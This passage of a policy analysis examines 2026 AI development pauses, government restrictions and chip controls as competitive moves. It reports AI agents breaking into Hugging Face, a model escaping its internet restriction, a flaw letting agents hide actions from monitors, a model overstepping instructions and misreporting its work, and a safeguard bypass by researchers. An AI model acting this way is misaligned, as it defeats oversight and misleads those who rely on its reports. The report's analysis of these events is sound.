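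It is also unclear what kind of lead he meant. A company that withholds a finished model loses sales and publicity but can still use the model internally, whereas delaying training slows its technical progress. Anthropic could therefore have lost most of its commercial lead during four months without a general release, but much less of its technical lead.

Losing the market lead might also make the company's restraint less influential. In his November essay, Amodei argues that safety practices spread through a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates and customers reward a company for its practices and other companies copy them. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

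OpenAI later used a similar release for GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September by offering it first to businesses so that they could fix their vulnerabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this to the restricted release of Mythos. OpenAI may have been matching that release, but officials had already made it split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers, so it had recent practice at staged releases and good reason to expect trouble without one.

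### OpenAI's pauses in July and August 2026

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in the summer of 2026. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

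OpenAI's 2023 policy required it to slow development at that point. A rule written in advance is more convincing than a decision made at the time, because rivals can see what will trigger it. However, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that the company was already rewriting the policy.

The work stopped in four stages.

1. Straight after the break-in, OpenAI halted the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these workloads one at a time.
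2. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for customers.
3. From 7 August it stopped internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.
4. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, when, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the new requirements were in place.

Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. However, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

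OpenAI gave no total cost. Experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), which is a small sum for a company of this size. The new monitoring is more expensive. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every *token* (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, which continues after training resumes.

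On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its pause in detail, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But about two weeks later it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan traces that pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

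Anthropic gave no exact dates for its pause. If the pause began soon after the incidents, some of Anthropic's training was probably stopped when it said in August that no pause was needed. Both statements can be true, since a company may choose to pause when its own rules don't require it, but a rival that read only the August statement would have misjudged how fast Anthropic was moving. Anthropic could have known about OpenAI's pause before it began its own, since Altman had mentioned one in July, as Axios reported.

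OpenAI's standing improved soon afterwards. On 3 September, sixteen days after it described the pause, it released GPT-6 Astra and said the model surpassed Anthropic's best. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models that week. These updates were probably already in preparation, since sixteen days is little time to plan and build a response.

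Astra's success doesn't show that the pause left OpenAI's position unharmed, because the large run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of the model and any harm would have appeared later. But the pause may have helped OpenAI keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers if it had not paused. His account suggests that by 2026 a company could lose staff by moving too fast. OpenAI's employees had also threatened to leave in 2023, over the removal of its chief executive.

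It is disputed whether the extra time made Astra safer. In OpenAI's own tests, the previous model tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of the hardest tasks, and Astra never did. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The tests measured different behaviour, so both results may be right.

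### OpenAI's second stop and the model it shelved

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training without internet access got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The procedure it had announced in August required staff to pause a run if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

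OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes a narrower halt, covering only training on tasks that involved external tools. OpenAI says it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

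During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed these problems before restarting. Outside evaluators had separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

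The monitoring lag can be large even when a company discloses a pause voluntarily. OpenAI announced the incident on 25 September, five days after it happened, and announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. A rival relying on these announcements would have wrongly thought the pause ran for the four weeks between them. If the rival had slowed down in response, it would have kept doing so for three weeks after the pause had ended.

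Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident and three days before OpenAI disclosed it. The release is therefore not evidence that a competitor took advantage of a pause.

On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had separately dropped plans for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model in the incident. In tests the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used external tools unsafely and misreported what it had done. It was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had found it hard to make a model more persistent without also making it overstep its instructions.

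Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Few developers have shelved a nearly finished model on safety grounds. But an assistant that lies about its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have delayed it even without any concern for public safety. OpenAI missed its planned October release, while Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

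### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's latest action differs from the summer pauses because no accident prompted it. Amodei said the company delayed pretraining to hold itself to a higher standard, and denied that there had been an incident or a credible concern about one. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It also held back the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, postponed full internal use of one model, and adopted the 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help make later ones more capable.

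Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay. Amodei wrote in a footnote that this research would recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Anthropic also kept updating the Mythos and Fable models it sells, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays".

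The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. According to Mathur, it set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Some of this work may benefit the company commercially, since the theft of a model would shorten its lead by far more than six weeks.

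The 14-day rule is much weaker than the 60-to-90-day rule Amodei wants for the whole industry. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, a Reuters story, describes the difference as a sign of competitive pressure. This is plausible, because Anthropic is accepting between a sixth and a quarter of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. That is roughly what one would expect from a company in a stag hunt that doubts the others will cooperate.

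OpenAI published its own essay on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Tech Trenches points out that the essay sets no numerical threshold or timetable. OpenAI supports restraint in principle, which requires much less sacrifice than matching a delay.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. Investors evidently did not panic, but they had been able to read about the delay for five weeks in the prospectus, which also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The share price should therefore already have reflected most of the delay's effect on how investors valued the company.

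It is too early to see a change in Anthropic's standing. Models normally reach customers months after pretraining starts, so if starting in January instead of November leaves a gap in Anthropic's products, it will appear well into 2027.

### How the pauses compare with the leads

The table compares the 2026 actions with Amodei's estimates of the leads, as reported by WPXI. It uses three months for the gap between American companies and six to 12 months for the gap with China.

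| Action | Length | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | About 4 months | More than all of it | 67% | 33% |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| OpenAI stops work after the September incident | 11 days | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least 6 weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |

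Each percentage assumes that the company made no progress during the delay and that its rivals carried on as before, but neither assumption is fully true. The figure for Mythos is the least reliable guide to capability because Anthropic already had the model.

Progress has also been speeding up, so a lead or delay of a given number of months represents a bigger difference in capability than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as Anthropic made in about three months the year before.

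The 14-day rule is hard to place in the table because it applies to each new model that advances the frontier. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and the new versions of Fable and Mythos 48 days apart. If every release on that schedule triggered the rule, the newest model would be off limits for capability research 29 per cent of the time. Anthropic could still use the previous model, so it would lose only the difference between the two.

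Amodei has an interest in estimating a short lead, because it makes his company's sacrifice look larger and strengthens his case for restricting chip exports to China. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated a much longer lead in November 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He argued that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. On that estimate, a six-week delay is 6 to 12 per cent of the lead.

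The two estimates may measure different things, since Alexander starts with computing power and Amodei compares finished models. Alexander says that most technical advances soon spread between the countries or get stolen, which would make the gap between models smaller than the gap in computing power. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic also described the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial and said their main task was to avoid squandering it.

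Alexander used his estimate to argue that safety rules would cost too little to lose America the race. He began with two nonprofits that test AI models, whose annual budgets he put at about $5 million and $15 million, and guessed that similar work might cost OpenAI $25 million. Training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1 per cent to the cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would make the figure closer to 1 per cent. Allowing another 1 per cent for stricter rules later, he concluded that the American advantage would fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

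His figures can also be converted into days. If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, and every doubling is worth the same amount of time, losing 2 per cent of computing power is equivalent to a delay of three to six days. A six-week delay is about seven to 13 times as long. It would be equivalent to cutting the tenfold advantage to between 7.7 and 8.8 times, which would still be a large lead. The United States could absorb one such delay, but nine to 17 would use up the whole advantage.

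This extends Alexander's argument beyond what he claimed. He was defending laws on testing and disclosure, and he noted that most people who want a pause want one that also binds China.

OpenAI's monitoring fits his argument less well. By the same conversion, a 20 per cent overhead on all of a country's AI computing would mean a loss of one to two months, more than OpenAI's two pauses combined. The real loss is smaller because the overhead applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. Still, a permanent safeguard that a company mentions in one line of a blog post may slow it more than a widely reported pause.

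### What outsiders cannot check

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the November delay happened, since only the company knew the original date. Amodei's essay also doesn't say that anyone checks the 14-day rule or keeps a public log of how the company uses a new model. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

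METR had access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, which ended before November, when pretraining was supposed to start. An evaluator with continuing access could confirm whether pretraining starts in January. To confirm that Anthropic had really meant to start in November, an evaluator would need planning documents from before the decision, such as orders for computing time. These probably exist, and Anthropic could show them to an outsider without publishing them.

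OpenAI's pauses have the same weakness. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Predictability matters for competition because a rival can't plan around a pause that ends whenever the other company decides. OpenAI restarted its large training run when it judged that its new requirements were in place, and Anthropic will end its delay when it is satisfied. These conditions do make sense for safety, since a fixed date would be arbitrary.

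Critics also point to the timing. Anthropic publicised the delay soon after listing its shares, and its first essay on pacing appeared ten days before it released Opus 5.5. Tech Trenches thinks warnings about danger repeatedly coincide with product launches and fundraising, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this.

The pattern in the essays' timing is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had so many launches and financial events. Of the 80 days from the first essay to the second, 69 fell within 11 days of a model release, the public prospectus or the listing. An essay published on a random day in that period would very likely have looked suspicious too.

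Even so, the listing gave Anthropic a motive to appear responsible, and Nolan reported in September that both it and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares. Outsiders can't tell from this motive whether the delays were real, but it gives them a reason to want evidence from someone who doesn't own the shares.

### Why no case isolates the effect of a pause

Measuring how a pause affected competition requires knowing how fast the company and its rivals would have moved without it, and none of these cases comes close to showing that.

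If Anthropic and OpenAI each became more cautious in the summer of 2026, its rival's pause is only one of several possible explanations. While Anthropic was recovering from its hold on Mythos that year, the government removed Anthropic's models from the market and then restricted OpenAI's. Both companies had accidents with their own agents in July, and employees at both signed the petition for slower development.

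The companies also chose when to pause, and may have picked times when a pause would do little harm to their business. OpenAI had Astra almost ready when it held back training for later versions. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay two weeks before releasing new versions of its best models. A company with nothing new to sell for the next few months might lose far more from the same pause, but it is also less likely to pause.

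Rivals' reactions are just as hard to identify. A training run takes weeks or months to prepare, so a product that appears soon after a pause was probably already in development when the pause began. Kimi K2 and Opus 5.5 were both released before the announcements they might seem to respond to. A competitor that did respond would change its internal schedule, which it has no reason to publish, and might not release a resulting model for half a year.

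The lack of a visible reaction from rivals is only weak evidence that pauses are harmless. None of the companies has said that it sped up, shortened its tests or bought more chips because a rival had paused. But a company that did so would be unlikely to announce it, especially in a year when all of them wanted to appear careful.

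## Governments that halted or restricted a developer's AI

A company that pauses its own work can choose a time when stopping does it little harm, but a government can stop it at a much worse time. The United States stopped Anthropic three days after the company released its two best models.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company switched both models off for everybody but kept selling less powerful ones, including Claude Opus 4.8.

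Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department sends to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Commerce often sends these to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had never sent one this broad.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the order. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets Commerce require a licence when military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain an item. The law firm doubts that either ground covers the order. Commerce had told industry in three published opinions that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and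 Congress was still considering a bill to control remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

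Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did not stop Chinese intelligence from getting anything this technique could have provided. Officials might still have feared that one narrow bypass would lead to a wider one, but they published no analysis. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said that other departments had not reviewed it, because the law didn't require them to.

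### What customers did in the 19 days

The best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets its users, mostly engineers, switch among hundreds of AI models. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reported that Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78 per cent more than American models.

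The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) breaks the month down by developer. The month's most important newcomer was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on 16 June, four days after the order. The table groups the post's figures, which are percentages of the tokens users sent to all models.

| Week in June | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google | Z.ai | Four other Chinese developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
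| 2–8 | 19.1 | 13.9 | 0 | 66.8 |
| 9–15 (Fable released, then withdrawn) | 20.7 | 11.6 | 0 | 67.6 |
| 16–22 | 17.7 | 12.0 | 4.7 | 62.5 |
| 23–29 | 17.6 | 11.8 | 6.7 | 59.1 |

The post's figures don't really support its conclusion that Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost. Anthropic lost about three percentage points after the order, while the four other Chinese developers lost more than eight, so Z.ai may have won most of its users from them. The zeros are also slightly too low, since an older Z.ai model already had between 1 and 2 per cent in the post's daily figures.

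The timing makes the order look even less important, because most of the growth in the five Chinese developers' traffic came before the order had been in force for a full working week. Multiplying their shares by OpenRouter's total traffic gives about 16 trillion tokens in the first week, 20 trillion in the second and 21 trillion in the last.

Price explains much of the rest. GLM-5.2 cost between a tenth and a twentieth as much per token as Anthropic's newest models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its work to Chinese models in response to sharply rising fees, and its chief executive said that this and other steps had nearly halved its AI spending. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that Chinese models took the top five places on OpenRouter in July, when Fable was back on sale. That could reflect lasting distrust of American suppliers, but it could also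 have happened if customers were simply looking for cheaper models.

Most companies shifted towards open models much less than OpenRouter's engineers did. Fortune reported that, in spending data from the payments company Ramp, the share of AI-buying businesses paying for platforms that host open models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July, but Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

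The order made some foreign customers worry about depending on American AI, and the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* treats that worry as an opportunity for Z.ai. But a company can't train a model like GLM-5.2 in four days. Z.ai already had a rival product ready and was lucky with its timing, so the release doesn't show that the order made Chinese developers speed up.

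### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it blocks more harmless programming requests too. The company promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, fast warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research, some of which continued existing work. Anthropic had said all along that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

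By Amodei's estimates, nineteen days is about a fifth of a three-month lead over American rivals and 5 to 10 per cent of the lead over China. The technical loss was smaller because the order did not stop training. But the order limited use inside the company more than Anthropic's own restriction of Mythos had, since foreign researchers lost access to the newest models for two weeks. The order therefore caused a small, mostly commercial shift, and there is no good evidence that it made anyone race harder.

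The government's action may have done more damage to developers' incentives to be open about danger. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, said that by describing its product as a weapon the company had in effect written the legal case against itself. Other developers now have a reason to say less about what their models can do. They have also learned that a report about a competitor's safeguards might get that competitor's best product taken off the market. Amazon is an odd example, because it sells Claude through its own cloud service, but a direct rival might be tempted to make such a report.

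### GPT-5.6 and the June executive order

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which called for a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer offers it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

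OpenAI was the next company to release a major model. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked for this. Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, that no single step created a licensing system but the steps together amount to one. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Officials have encouraged this reading. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. According to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI,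 but What About the Government?*, senior official Emil Michael has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not cooperate. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was also critical, calling the order an involuntary approval system on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6.

The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for competition between states because the UK's AI Security Institute is one of the few bodies outside the United States that tests these models before or soon after release. If the institute lost access, other governments would know less about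 what American developers had built. Semafor's milder explanation for the secrecy is that officials have barely worked out their methods and don't have much to hide.

A pre-release check could solve part of the problem that the game models describe, because a government can make every company wait. If every American developer waited 30 days, their order would stay the same, but the national lead would shrink by at most a twelfth to a sixth, on Amodei's estimates.

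This only works if the rule is the same for everyone and companies know it in advance. A secret rule lets an administration delay one company's model while approving a competitor's, which is what worries Conner. A company that suspects favouritism might focus on pleasing officials or rush a release before the rules change. So far the evidence is slight. The 12-day restriction probably cost OpenAI some sales, and no rival is known to have released anything earlier because of it. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, argues that such limits risk letting Chinese developers win in foreign markets. That fear is reasonable if the delays grow, but 12 days is too short to test it.

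### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the government had punished the same company, Anthropic, for being too restrictive. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including in its most sensitive operations. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Limiting how a customer can use a model is a narrower step than withholding it, but it raises the same question of whether a developer can hold back alone.

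In February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems the day after the government acted against its competitor, according to the Center for American Progress. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain under two separate laws, so that the Pentagon could also stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, but no court has assessed that figure.

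Courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public statements (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Washington majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The government's evidence was that Claude had declined to answer researchers at one agency, and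 that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

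Military business shifted from Anthropic to OpenAI within days. Competition between states changed much less, because the Pentagon replaced one American supplier with another. The effect on safety is harder to judge. A developer considering limits now knows that its largest potential customer may blacklist it and that a competitor may take the work. This gives companies a stronger reason to cut safety, which is destabilising by the definition used here. But the fact that OpenAI signed doesn't show that it accepted fewer safeguards than it otherwise would have, and the exclusion hasn't ruined Anthropic, which held the largest stock-market listing on record in November.

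The government imposed the penalty, though. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon should simply have bought from someone else, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If it had, Anthropic would have lost a contract, and other developers would have had much less to fear from setting their own limits.

The dispute also makes the June order harder to interpret. Some observers saw the order as further punishment, while Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was punishment or extreme caution about national security. A foreign government would find the motive at least as hard to determine.

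### Emergency powers and nationalisation

The June order restricted whom Anthropic could serve. A fuller seizure of control would let the government decide what an AI company can build, or whether it can build at all.

Emergency production powers are the milder option because the company would keep its owners and managers. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, let presidents make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other work. A government might use such a power to make an AI developer give the military computing time or a version of a model without the usual limits.

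Nationalisation would transfer the models, the data centres or the company to the state. The US Constitution requires compensation for seized property, and investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed. A president would probably also need approval from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills, even though he said the war in Korea depended on them.

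A government that seizes a developer can't seize what its researchers know, and they may leave. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together in 2023, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign. When the June order locked foreign staff out of Anthropic's models, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that it would convince many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. A seizure that imposed strict citizenship rules could therefore strengthen the rival state it was meant to contain.

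One argument that seizure would calm other states is that a government that owned all the leading projects could halt them together, whereas a company can halt only its own. The government could also sign an agreement and open its data centres to foreign inspectors. Having fewer competitors also helps in itself, as it did in the three-company model.

The opposite case is that rivals would see a national project as a bid for dominance, because it would put the best researchers, most of the computing power and the armed forces under a single command. Under MAIM, other states are supposed to sabotage projects much like this.

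This fear may be a little overstated for China, whose military researchers already treat American companies' abilities as an extension of state power. Nationalisation might confirm that belief more than create a new one. The government's next steps would probably matter more. A halt that inspectors could check would weaken the motive for a preventive attack, while pooling everyone's chips for one enormous training run would strengthen it. But rivals would learn of the seizure within hours and of its purpose only after a monitoring lag. A government that keeps even its testing rules secret would struggle to reassure them in the meantime.

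### Chip export controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These unilateral controls slow China and leave American developers free to race. The government's motives are mixed. Officials cited Chinese weapons programmes and human rights abuses, but a few weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Some supporters of pacing AI development, including Amodei, think the controls help safety because a larger lead would give American companies room to slow down.

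The controls seem to have hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. After DeepSeek's breakthrough the following winter, experts cited in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, by the American think tank IAPS, put Chinese AI seven to ten months behind American AI. IAPS expected the controls' effect to grow and help the United States keep or extend its lead.

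By November 2026 Amodei's estimate was six to 12 months, so the gap in time had hardly changed. Chip controls may have worked, since China might otherwise have caught up. But the gap would also have stayed about the same if Chinese developers were copying American advances after a fairly constant delay. In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet detected, and chip controls do little to prevent distillation.

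There is good evidence of substitution too. The United States put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its export blacklist in January 2025. Seventeen months later the company released GLM-5.2, built on chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Tom's Hardware concludes that a Chinese company can now produce a model of this class without American chips, but that Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's. Huawei claims that a cluster of 1,000 of its chips handled post-training for DeepSeek's V4 model. Post-training usually takes much less computing than pretraining, so the claim, even if true, doesn't show that China can replace Nvidia's chips at the largest scale.

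China made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, so the US export controls of 2022 can't have created that ambition. But the controls did give Chinese AI companies, which had preferred Nvidia, a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and a chipmaker improves faster when it has demanding customers.

American policy has been too inconsistent for a clean test. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. By July 2026 the export-control bureau had gone nine months without adding anyone to its blacklist, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cites. When the administration barred the British from using Claude in June, Ball pointed out that this contradicted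 its willingness to sell advanced chips to China.

The controls have probably shifted the balance in America's favour by leaving China further behind than it would otherwise be. The case that they also destabilised the balance between states is stronger than for any other action here, because they gave China a lasting reason to build faster. This destabilising effect may outlast America's gain. As Chinese developers come to rely on Chinese chips, Washington loses the ability to slow them by withholding American ones. Inspectors would also find it harder to verify a future pause by tracking chip sales, since they would need records from Huawei as well as from Nvidia.

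Open models weaken the controls in another way. Once a Chinese developer has published a model, anyone with servers can run it, including American data centres, even if a shortage of chips in China slows the training of the developer's next model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* lists Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that can offer such models to their customers.

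## How rivals and governments answered calls to slow down

Companies and governments can choose whether to follow a call to slow down, a choice that chip controls don't give China. Their answers to such calls therefore give some idea of how they would respond to a unilateral safety action.

### Promises with conditions attached

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its safety policy to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities, regardless of what other developers did. It removed the promise in early 2026.

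Anthropic's newer promises are looser than the one it made in 2023. In June it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In November Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This second promise doesn't depend on rivals, but it depends on a belief that only the company can report. It is therefore hard to see how anyone could catch Anthropic breaking it, whereas an outsider with enough access could have caught a breach of the 2023 promise.

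Under the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would have to judge that doing so added little to the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August 2026.

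Because OpenAI must stay more protective than a careless rival, lowering its safeguards gives that rival no excuse to lower its own further, so the decline stops there. But the least careful developer then determines how far every company with such a clause can lower its safeguards. The clause also makes no provision for raising safeguards when a rival becomes more careful.

Anthropic's June offer works in the other direction, and a sensible player in a stag hunt would make the same offer. But two companies can both make it and still carry on, each waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

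### The calls of June, July and September

Anthropic made the June offer in *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on *recursive self-improvement*, the point at which an AI system could design and train its own successor without human help. The report argued that the world should have the option of a slowdown but did not announce one. It expressed scepticism about a lone pause, which it said "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing public deliberation. It added that everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

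On this account, a pause is worthwhile only if several well-resourced developers in more than one country stop under the same conditions and can each check on the others. They must also agree in advance what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

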